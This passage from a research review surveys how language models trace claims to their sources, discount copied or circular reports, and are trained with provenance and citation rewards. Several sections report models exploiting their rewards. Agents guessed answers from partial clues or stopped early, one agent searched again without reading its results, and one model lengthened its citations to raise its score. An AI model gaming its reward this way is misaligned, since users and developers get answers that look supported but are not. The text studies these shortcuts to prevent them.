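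where α and β set how much each part counts. For the content score, a program matches each sentence the model wrote to the closest sentence in a reference answer and measures how much wording they share in the same order. For the provenance score, it goes the other way. It matches each reference sentence to the closest one the model wrote and calculates the F1 score of the triples. In both cases, a pair of sentences that are too far apart in meaning earns nothing.

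A triple counts only if all three parts match. Suppose the model gives the right sentences for the inspector and the engineer but wrongly labels the first a quotation. One of its two triples is right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A triple that cites the press release instead of the inspection report also earns nothing, but only because the answer key names the report. If the key named the press release, the reward would teach the model to cite a document that only relays the claim.

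Wei and colleagues compared GenProve with 14 models that received instructions and an example but no training on the task. GenProve's F1 score for triples was 51.2, compared with 44.6 for the best of the others, the much larger GLM-4.5. A language model also graded each relation from 0 to 5. The table shows five of the 15 systems:

| Model | F1 for triples | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
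| GenProve | 51.2 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 32.5 | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

All five models are much better at marking quotations than inferences. Three experts who rated 200 examples found the same pattern, giving GenProve 4.16 for quotation and 1.94 for inference. The gap partly reflects the grading rules. If an answer needs the inference label and a model never uses it, the model scores zero for inference, even if it cites the right sentence but labels the relation a compression. TROVE's annotators also had trouble agreeing on these relations.

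GenProve had the advantage of training on answers from the same annotation process as the test. The experts gave GPT-5 the second-highest average, although its F1 score was the fourth lowest. Matching triples exactly probably penalises reasonable citations that are not in the answer key. When Wei and colleagues scored only whether GenProve cited the right documents, its F1 rose to 92, so most of its errors were in choosing the sentence or the relation.

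They also tried leaving out parts of the training:

| Training | F1 for triples | Similarity to the reference wording (BLEU) | Overall grade (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning, then both rewards | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning, then the provenance reward only | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| Fine-tuning, then the content reward only | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |

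Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all the accuracy of the triples. Rewarding provenance alone raised it by another ten points but moved the answers away from the reference wording. Rewarding content alone made all the results worse, even the content, possibly because the content score averages over the sentences the model writes. The model can raise that score by writing only the sentences most likely to be right, whereas the provenance score averages over the reference sentences and falls when one is left out. Developers who want full chains should probably score them against everything a chain ought to contain.

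GenProve's labels describe how the model used a page, not how the page's author reached the claim. If the model copies "the bridge closed because of a cracked beam" from a newspaper, the correct label is quotation, which doesn't show the newspaper's inference about the county. Even a correct inference label shows only that an inference was made. To report the inference itself, the model would also have to state the missing premise, as an entailment tree does.

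### From supplied documents to the open web

Most of these tests give the model the material in which it has to find the link:

| Test | What the researchers supply | What the system has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues; Wei and colleagues | The source documents | The source sentences and relations |
| Liu and colleagues | The relevant passage | The type of error |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | A log of everything the system read and wrote | The supporting sentences and the step where an error entered |
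| Wu and colleagues | The citation graph | Whether a citation misrepresents its source |
| Guo and colleagues | Up to 86,822 candidate documents | The documents that a text reuses |
| Choi and colleagues | An excerpt and live access to Semantic Scholar | The paper that the author cited |

Only CiteGuard searches a live collection, and that collection consists of scholarly papers, which are unusually easy to trace because they nearly always have authors, dates and reference lists. The earlier audits of research agents covered the open web but checked only the step from the agent's sentence to the page it cited. None of these tests has a model trace a claim on an ordinary web page back to whoever first observed the fact.

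Errors also accumulate along a chain, as Forethought warned. A model that found each of the three links behind the blog post as often as DeepSeek-R1 finds a missing citation would reach the inspection report about 32% of the time, if its errors were independent. Newer models would probably do better. But some of what a claim rests on, such as the county's reasons for closing the bridge, is not online.

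## Do models discount reports that share an origin?

Some models discount reports that share an origin, at least when the pages show which cites which. But most of the models researchers tested for this in 2026 did not. Several could identify a shared origin when asked about it but ignored it in an ordinary answer.

### Five pages and one guess

In LaunderBench, the test that includes the founding of Veramoor, a model reads five short pages about something fictional and answers a question. The prompt shows which page cites which and asks the model to say how well established the answer is. In each of 100 scenarios, every page leads back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess on a forum, an unsourced wiki edit or satire that somebody took for fact. Jiao and colleagues count an answer as double counting if it presents the claim as established.

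A model could pass all 100 scenarios by doubting everything. To rule this out, 96 of the scenarios have a matched control in which at least two independent records support the same claim, which a good model should accept.

A weak origin often admits its weakness, though, and a model might react to the words "only a guess" without following a single citation. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote another 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page has the same neutral tone. The two versions of a pair differ in only two citations, so that the pages lead back to one registry entry in one version and to two separate entries in the other. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model presented as established:

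| Model | One weak origin | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
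| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

When the reports shared one weak origin, seven models double counted them in 29% to 96% of the scenarios, and five did so in no more than 5%. Those five also accepted most of the claims backed by independent records, so they were not doubting everything. Sonnet accepted the fewest, partly because it distrusted the fictional pages' placeholder web addresses, which end in ".example". Among the six models that double counted most, 79% of the failed answers cited agreement between several sources.

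On the neutral pages, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers much when the citations changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, also accepted 18% of the claims with one origin and 99% of those with two. Haiku and Sonnet had rarely failed on the weak origins, but they accepted more than half of the neutral claims that rested on a single entry, so they had evidently been reacting to the origin's wording. When Jiao and colleagues rewrote the registry entries as personal guesses, no model accepted more than 4% of the claims, even those with two origins.

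Sensitivity to wording would not help much with the bridge, where nobody admits to guessing and only the citations reveal the shared origin.

A registry can be a good source, so accepting a claim that rests on one registry entry isn't necessarily a mistake. A model that requires little evidence might notice the shared origin and still call the claim established both times. So the neutral pages identify models that citations influence, but they can't prove that the other models ignore citations.

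The percentages also depend on which model wrote the scenarios. Claude Opus wrote the original 100, and GPT-4o-mini double counted on 96% of them. Its rate fell to 37% on 30 new scenarios written by o3 and 47% on 30 written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the ten commercial models still split into the same two groups. The five that had rarely double counted never did so on the new scenarios, while the other five did so at least 17% of the time.

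### Knowing the origin and using it

In another version of the scenarios, an editor's note on one page stated that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source. With this note, each of the twelve models double counted at most 4% of the time. The models could act on a shared origin when a note pointed it out, so their failure must have been either in finding the origin or in using it.

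To find out which, Jiao and colleagues gave three models increasingly direct help on 30 scenarios. The weakest of the three, GPT-4o-mini, did as follows:

| Help for GPT-4o-mini | Scenarios with double counting, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The full citation graph | 22 |
| A list of the origins | 6 |
| Its own structured analysis of the sources | 4 |
| A stated source type, or a statement of how strongly it may assert the claim | 0 |

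The citation graph contains all the information in the lower rows, but GPT-4o-mini mostly failed to draw the conclusion from it. GPT-4.1-mini needed only an instruction to trace the claim, and Haiku rarely made the mistake even without that instruction.

Listing the links explicitly can even make a model less accurate. In a separate task, models had to label how each person in a chain of reports had learned a fact. GPT-4o labelled all 60 relayed reports correctly when it worked from prose, but called 29 of them first-hand when the prompt listed the links. GPT-4.1 improved with the list, making one such error instead of 15.

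In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, can recognize that reports share an origin without fully using that knowledge. They used clinical trials, which often produce several papers each. For example, the STRIVE trial tested the drug erenumab against migraine. Its researchers published a main report and later a further analysis of the same patients. A separate trial, ARISE, tested the drug on other people.

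Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the main STRIVE report and asked which of the other two papers came from an independent study. It correctly chose ARISE in all 10 calls. In separate calls, they gave it the main report and the later STRIVE analysis and asked it to assess the evidence for the drug. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all 5 calls. The results were the same for two other treatments, one for asthma and one for kidney disease.

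A second paper from the same trial can still add information, so a model may reasonably become more confident after reading it. The mistake was marking the paper as independent. In all 45 control calls, which repeated a passage exactly or added nothing relevant, GPT-5.5 correctly treated the evidence as duplicate or unchanged.

Krishna and colleagues then told models to combine the evidence by trial and gave them the trial identifiers. They tested this on two more topics, HIV treatment and lung cancer. The instruction reduced the number of calls in which GPT-5.5 wrongly credited the second paper from 4 out of 5 to none on each topic, and the model still counted the independent trial every time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the mistake in every call on both topics even with the instruction.

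The study covers only 14 clinical topics, and just five of them isolate the question of whether two papers share a trial. The repeated calls use identical inputs, so they show that GPT-5.5 is consistent on those topics but not how often it would make the mistake on others. The smaller models also returned many answers in an invalid format, which left some comparisons unresolved.

GPT-5.5 failed here even though it responded more strongly than any of the other eleven models to the citations on LaunderBench's neutral pages. This may be because in LaunderBench the model is shown the citations and asked directly how well established the answer is. In the medical test, the model had to detect that two papers with different titles came from one trial while assessing something else.

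The gap also appears with other facts about sources. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In some, two sources disagree, and one was right on seven of eight earlier occasions while the other was right on four. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the better record at least 99% of the time. Swapping the two records reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices completely but had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's.

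Better prompts narrowed this gap for some models. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts after the scenario, the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 to 26 percentage points. Organising the same facts as a record of sources added little, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64 points. These changes barely affected the results for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

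Kawada and Kellis found an extreme version of the gap in a task that doesn't involve sources. They asked models to check a proposed solution to a logic problem and, in a separate trial, to solve the problem with the same proposal in view. Models that had correctly rejected a wrong proposal when checking it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. In a Llama model, they could read the verdict on an answer from the model's internal activity, but altering that activity barely changed the model's answer. In a Gemma model, altering the activity did change the answer.

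A model can therefore pass a test of whether it recognizes that reports share an origin and still count them as separate evidence. Similarly, a model that reports dependency chains could give a correct chain but a conclusion that ignores it.

### Passing the judgment on

In many research systems, one model reads the pages and another writes the answer. Jiao and colleagues tested whether a judgment about sources survives that step. Four OpenAI models wrote answers without seeing the pages, working only from notes. The table shows how many of the 100 weak-origin claims each one presented as established:

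| Model writing the answer | Its own summary | Its own summary and label | Claude Opus's summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

The label is one field in a short record that also gives the claimed value, whether anyone verified it independently, and the basis for that judgment. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for a label, it correctly marked 97 of the 100 claims as weak or circular. But its written summaries evidently left out this weakness, because 76 of the answers it wrote from them called the claim established. Attaching the label reduced that number to three.

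With Claude Opus's records, the four models also accepted all 384 sound claims in the matched controls. A record written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as structured data. When Opus instead wrote a free summary, with instructions to explain how well grounded the claim was, the four models still avoided double counting but accepted only 344 of the 384 claims, because the summaries added unnecessary qualifications. A fixed record seems to work because no later model can reword it.

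The models followed wrong records just as closely. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the records, and it wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 weak claims as independently supported. The four models presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers where the label was wrong, and in none of the 236 where it was right. A developer who uses this method needs to choose the labelling model carefully and test it on good evidence as well as bad. Mistral-7B labelled all 100 weak claims correctly, but it called nearly everything weak and got only one of the 96 controls right.

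A cheap model can do the labelling. GPT-5 mini labelled every weak claim and every control correctly, and the whole process cost about $1.50 per 1,000 questions with it, compared with $12.80 for having Opus answer them directly. But GPT-5 mini also never double counted when it answered from the pages itself, so a separate record may be unnecessary for a single question. A record is more useful when several models or people will rely on the same judgment.

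Each record covered only one claim, and Jiao and colleagues did not test reports with many claims. The labels also had no option for a single sound source that other pages repeat. The bridge example would fit that description if the engineer had never measured the crack. Jiao and colleagues have since added a count of independent sources to the record.

A label such as "weak or circular" is itself a small verdict, so anyone who wants to check it still needs the dependency chain.

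### How much does repetition persuade a model?

News stories are a natural place to look for double counting, because newspapers often print the same agency report. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The models saw one news report of the claim or several, all from different invented outlets. In one condition, a note stated that the reports were all reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted:

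| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected, since they had only the reports to go on. The error is accepting claims more often with three copies of a report than with one. Llama and phi4 both made this error, and the note did not significantly help either. The number of outlets also seems to have affected their answers. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

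Gemini 2.5 Pro made a different mistake. It had accepted 64% of the claims based on a single report, but with the note it accepted none. It also rejected all the true claims. Copies shouldn't make the original report less credible. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model took the note as a warning and was not counting sources at all.

A developer can also remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues simulated a news feed in which a network of outlets copied false claims, and showed four models only the earliest report from each group of copies. The models' acceptance rate then fell by 10 to 24 percentage points for copied false claims and by at most 4.2 points on average for true claims.

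The filter compared the wording of articles, so it missed every copy that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues then tried flagging articles that added few names, dates or numbers to the earlier report, since rewritten copies usually add few. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the real articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add new details.

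*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested repetition with real web pages. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 passages arguing for either side. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade showed four models passages that contradicted their initial answers. Different passages changed 63% to 68% of the answers, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single passage changed 70% to 77%.

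This evidence is weaker than it first appears. GroupQA averages fewer than five passages for each side of a question, so the models may have seen more paraphrases than different passages. Most of the passages are also weak, and a paraphrased passage at least stays relevant. For Llama 3.1 70B, different passages were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. Repetition had less influence when the model also saw a passage on each side at the start.

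Zhang and colleagues separated repetition from independence more cleanly, and some of their models handled it well. Their scenarios spell out which original record each message passes on. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effects on its choice were:

| Change to the evidence | Effect on the model's choice |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same report | 2.0 points |
| Add another speaker who passes on the same record | 5.7 points |
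| Give that speaker a separate record | 58.7 points |

A separate record also had a large effect on GPT-5.4 (75 points) and GPT-6 Sol (42 points). But the effect on GPT-6 Sol was less than one point in another set of scenarios, where Zhang and colleagues also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence. So a model may account for shared origins in one set of scenarios but not in another.

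A smaller response to a repeated report doesn't always mean that the model has recognised a copy. In the account that Kawada and Kellis give, each new message also weakens the model's hold on what it believed before:

log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + strength of the message.

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a *w* of 1. In arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured a *w* between 0.20 and 0.65 for the nine models they tested. Suppose a model starts at even odds and receives two equally strong messages. The first adds its full strength, but the second adds only 20% to 65% as much, because the model discounts the first when it receives the second. The formula gives the same result whether the second message is a copy or an independent report. Kawada and Kellis did find that agreeing messages added less together than separately.

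An experiment therefore has to compare a copy with an independent report, as LaunderBench does with its neutral pages and Zhang and colleagues do in their scenarios. If it only repeats messages, researchers could mistake this general fading for an ability to recognise copies.

### Discounting by the right amount

Most of these experiments use reports that are either copies or independent, but reports can also share only part of their error, as when three engineers judge the same photograph of a beam. Shao and colleagues used the exact weights for such cases to grade four language models on 2,976 problems, each with two sources and three reports per source. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly the errors within a source were correlated, and the model had to give a probability.

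Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer on all but one or two problems. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation. When the three reports from a source were perfectly correlated, and so worth only one, Haiku counted them as about 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed close to the starting probability, whatever the reports showed.

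Opus and Sol may have done better partly because they could reason before answering. Shao and colleagues ran Haiku and Luna with reasoning turned off.

They then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. Expressed as typical errors in percentage points, the results were:

| Correlation within a source | Opus and Sol, no instruction | Opus and Sol, "count once" | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, "count once" |
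|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 1 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | under 1 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | under 1 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | under 1 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Opus and Sol got worse because they followed the instruction exactly. They had already weighed the reports correctly, and the rule introduced error by discarding evidence. Without the instruction, Haiku double counted more as the correlation rose, while the rule's error shrank, so the instruction hurt Haiku at low correlations and helped it at high ones. Luna rarely followed the rule but improved a little when the reports were independent, where its typical error fell from 28 to 25 points. The instruction seems mainly to have moved Luna away from its starting probability.

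A gentler instruction told the model that a copy adds nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that it should avoid counting too much or too little. This instruction did almost no harm. Opus and Sol remained nearly exact, but it helped Haiku much less than "count once" did at high correlations. A developer who doesn't know how a model weighs reports would do better to test it with and without an instruction than to assume that "count each source once" is safe.

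Since real pages don't state a correlation, Shao and colleagues also described the dependence in words, at one of four levels from weak to strong. Opus and Sol still adjusted their weights in the right direction. At the second-lowest level, for example, Opus counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 independent ones, compared with an exact value of 1.70.

### How far do invented scenarios carry to the open web?

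With invented claims, the model can't already know the answer, and the researchers know exactly where each claim came from. But every scenario in LaunderBench shows which page cites which, while many real web pages cite no sources.

Copying is common on real news sites. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, about four-fifths were real copies, mostly agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner, and the rest only shared standard text. The true share of dependent articles is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were only part of the archive and the search could not find rewritten stories. The study shows how often a model will encounter copies, but not how often the copied claims are false.

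Jiao and colleagues also tested 20 real cases of circular reporting, such as the hoax that a man named Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. When given only pages that repeated the false claim, GPT-4o-mini presented it as established in 12 of the 20 cases and Claude Opus did so in one. Adding a page that exposed the error or traced its source reduced these counts to one for GPT-4o-mini and zero for Opus. For ten of the cases, they also tried adding the unsourced Wikipedia edit where the claim had first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still presented the claim as established in seven of the ten, apparently treating the edit as another source that agreed. These results are consistent with those from the invented cases, but Opus had already learned in training that some of the stories were false.

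A search may also fail to return the origin. In a small trial on 30 of the invented scenarios, Jiao and colleagues removed the page where the claim began and left only the confident repetitions. Double counting rose from 2 cases to 23 for GPT-4o-mini, and from none to 5 for Claude Haiku. Haiku's increase is not surprising, because it had relied on the origin's wording in the main test.

Many of the models in these studies are no longer current. Jiao and colleagues collected answers in June and July 2026, and most of the models that double counted heavily, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were already old by then. The experiments with copied news and GroupQA used models from the Gemini 2.5, Llama 3 and Qwen3 generations. The newest models studied, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, took only the probability test by Shao and colleagues, in which the prompt described the dependence. That test shows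 that they can discount related reports correctly, but not whether they would notice the relation themselves while reading web pages.

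## How are models trained to report and use dependencies?

Prompts and attached labels help some models discount copies, but only when a developer adds them. Training could teach models to discount copies without them. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to report dependencies only if the reward depends on them.

WebGPT and GopherCite used rewards from human raters. Rating by hand is slow, and a rater who sees that three pages support a sentence may not notice that two of them copied the third. Researchers have since replaced most of the raters with programs. Some programs check whether the cited text supports the answer. Others remove the cited text and measure how the model's probabilities change. A few researchers invent small worlds in which they know where every report came from, so they can calculate exactly what a model should conclude.

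### Taking the cited text away

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the removal test into a reward. Their model reads a long document, writes a statement and cites particular sentences for it. If the citation is necessary, the statement should become much less likely once the cited sentences are gone. If the citation is sufficient, the statement should stay likely when only the cited sentences are left. For a statement *R*, a context *C* and cited sentences *E*, the two scores are

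necessity = log p(*R* | *C*) − log p(*R* | *C* without *E*), and

sufficiency = log p(*R* | *E*) − log p(*R* | *C*).

When they are added together, the probability given the full context cancels out:

reward = log p(*R* | *E*) − log p(*R* | *C* without *E*).

Nobody has to label anything, because the model supplies both probabilities. Take the earlier example, in which the inspection report and the press release both give the crack's width, and add the council's maintenance schedule, which doesn't. With the same invented probabilities, the rewards are:

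| What the model cites | Probability with only the cited pages | Probability without them | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance schedule | 0.03 | 0.90 | −3.40 |
| Press release | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| Inspection report | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Inspection report and press release | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.40 |

The reward is good at excluding irrelevant pages. But when a page has copies, citing only one of them earns almost no reward. The model has to cite every copy to earn the full reward, which produces a flat list of sources.

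Copies are less of a problem within a single document, which is where Chuang and colleagues mostly used the reward. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to cite. For each statement, the model proposed ten possible citations, and a program kept the one with the highest reward. The differences in reward could be small. In one example, the model's original citation, which missed a relevant sentence and included an irrelevant one, scored 0.547, while the corrected citation scored 0.578.

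They then used about 2,000 questions to train the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. On five sets of questions, average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9 out of 100, and the correctness of the answers barely changed. The F1 scores relied on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the citations supported the statements, so training with a reward based on removal also improved support.

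The selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, and at first the model just learned to cite more text. Its average citation grew from 84 tokens to 153, and on one set of questions F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by padding the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer indicated which citation was better. F1 on that set then rose to 71.5.

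### Rewarding only the facts that connect

Developers often train search agents on puzzle questions with an outcome reward, which is 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else. An agent can earn this reward by guessing the answer from a few of the clues. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) saw this happen during training and designed "citation-aware rubric rewards" to prevent it.

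Take the question "An inspector who trained at a college founded in 1904 found a crack in a bridge. Which town is the bridge in?" The reward works as follows:

1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single facts. It also marks the hidden entities, which are the names an agent has to find. Here they are the town, the bridge, the inspector and the college.
2. A judge model looks for those names in the agent's final response. A fact stays in play only if the response names every entity in it.
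3. The judge reads the pages that the agent cited and decides whether they support each remaining fact, with the names filled in.
4. A program starts from the agent's answer and moves from entity to entity along the supported facts. Any fact it can't reach earns nothing.

The reward is the number of facts reached divided by the number of facts in the question. Suppose the agent names all four entities, but none of its pages shows that this inspector found the crack:

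| Fact | Do the cited pages support it? | Does it connect to the town? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is in the town | yes | yes |
| The inspector found a crack in the bridge | no | no |
| The inspector trained at the college | yes | no |
| The college opened in 1904 | yes | no |

Three of the four facts have support, but the reward is only 1/4. The agent could have picked any inspector from that college, and nothing ties this one to the bridge.

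Zhang and colleagues combine this with the outcome reward. The total is

0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × (rubric reward ÷ best rubric reward among the attempts at the same question).

If this attempt named the right town and another attempt connected all four facts, this one would score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775. It would score zero if it named the wrong town, however well the agent had documented its answer. When Zhang and colleagues also gave wrong answers credit for their facts, the trained model did worse on all four of their benchmarks.

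They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 questions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on four tests of difficult web research:

| Test | 4B before | 4B, outcome only | 4B, both rewards | 30B before | 30B, outcome only | 30B, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 14.1 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
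| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 16.6 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 44.3 | 41.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA | 46.0 | 41.1 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.1 | 56.3 |

Training with the combined reward raised scores by an average of 8 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger one, compared with training on the outcome reward alone. In four of the eight comparisons, training on outcomes alone made the model worse. Each model had 128,000 tokens of context in these tests, twice as much as in training. With the same limit as in training, the combined reward's advantage shrank to 5.1 and 2.6 points. This fits the explanation that agents trained on outcomes alone had learned to stop early and made little use of the extra context.

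Without the connection step, the smaller model's average fell by nearly 5 points, because agents learned to document facts about entities unrelated to their answer. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many facts the larger model connected on some BrowseComp questions, which averaged about ten facts each. It connected an average of 4.5 before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on outcomes, and 5.2, or about half, after training on both.

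The chain in this method links the facts in a question, not the documents that support them, so a model still gets the same reward for citing the blog post as for citing the inspection report. The method also needs questions that state their own clues, so it doesn't work for a question like "Why did the bridge close?", which contains no clues to check.

### Does rewarding faithful reasoning cost accuracy?

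An extra reward might distract a model from getting the answer right. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested this on Search-R1, an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. They also measured how often the agent's reasoning after a search properly used the results. Accuracy was a poor guide to how often it did so. On seven sets of questions, a version with an added reward for correct formatting was right 43.6% of the time, slightly more often than the standard version. But the version with the formatting reward properly used the search results in only 36% of cases, compared with 61% for the standard version. It often searched again without discussing what it had just read.

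They then added a reward for using the results, with a weight of 0.05 against 1 for a correct answer. Its effect depended on when they introduced it:

| Training | Correct answers | Search results used properly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 43.1% | 61% |
| Both rewards from the start | 43.3% | 77% |
| Second reward phased in after one pass through the data | 44.7% | 70% |

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the early reward stopped the model from exploring different ways to solve a problem. The model did not become less accurate in either case, but a developer who wanted the most faithful reasoning would have to give up the small gain in accuracy.

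The improvement in faithfulness may be partly an artefact, because the same reward model, trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplied the reward and scored the final results. The agent may have learned to produce what that model accepts, although the model's judgments did match a researcher's on 91 of 100 examples. "Faithful" also has a weaker meaning here than in the removal tests. The reward model compares the reasoning with the search results, and this comparison can't show that the results caused the reasoning.

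In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their models the documents instead of having them search. The models had to write a plan, a list of the documents they would use, their reasoning and an answer. Simple rules gave three rewards, for the right format, the right documents and the right answer. A judge model gave a fourth, based on whether the reasoning followed the plan, kept to the listed documents, led to the answer and made only claims that the documents supported.

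The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of questions that each require several documents:

| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| Rule-based rewards only | 51.5 | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| Rule-based rewards and the judge's reward | 53.1 | 64.1 | 78.2 |

The judge's reward for faithfulness added less than two points on each set, and the rest of the gain came from the rules. The rules also produced most of the improvement in faithfulness itself. On MuSiQue, the share of answers with consistent and supported reasoning rose from 58% to 82% with the rules alone and to 84% with the judge's reward added. A developer on a small budget could therefore start with the rules, which need a list of the right documents but no judge.

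Very small models didn't benefit. One with half a billion parameters learned the four-part format but got almost no answers right. Liu and colleagues used the same judge for training and scoring, although two human annotators agreed with 93% of its decisions on a sample of 500 answers.

Both studies used short factual questions with known answers. Rewarding correct answers keeps the model from writing reasoning that satisfies the judge but doesn't lead to the correct answer. A contested question, such as whether a council neglected its bridge, has no agreed answer to reward, so these results don't show how the training would work on such questions.

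### Rewarding independent origins

The rewards described so far treat two copies of a report the same as two independent reports. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, designed a reward that distinguishes copies from independent reports. They first looked at 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed Tencent's own check for correctness, but in a third of them the model had cited several pages that led back to one origin.

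Their grader applies up to six checks in order and stops at the first failure. The label is the number of the failed check, or 7 if the answer passes every check that applies to it, and the reward is (label − 1) ÷ 6. An answer about the bridge fails the third check if it cites the inspection report and the press release, but passes it if it cites the inspection report and the engineer's measurement.

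Real answers rarely reached the later checks, so the grader needed artificial examples to learn from. Zhao and colleagues planted extra documents among real search results and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen point. At first, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and short length caught 90% of the planted documents with no false alarms, so a grader could have learned to spot them instead of tracing their origins. Zhao and colleagues then matched each planted document's style to the surrounding pages, and the rule caught none.

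After training on these examples, the small model Qwen3-4B gave the right label in 84% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38%. GLM-5.3-Flash, which is 80 times larger, got 87% without special training.

Zhao and colleagues then used the small grader to train Qwen3-8B, which wrote answers from fixed search results and could not search again. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded its answers to 512 questions before and after training:

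| Label | Why the answer stopped there | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim has no valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one source supports the claim | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Several sources support it, but they share one origin | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | The sources conflict, and the answer ignores this | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | The answer misstates the agreement, or doesn't attribute the conflict to its sources | 53 | 123 |
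| 6 | The answer weighs the conflicting sources badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | The answer passes every check | 25 | 50 |

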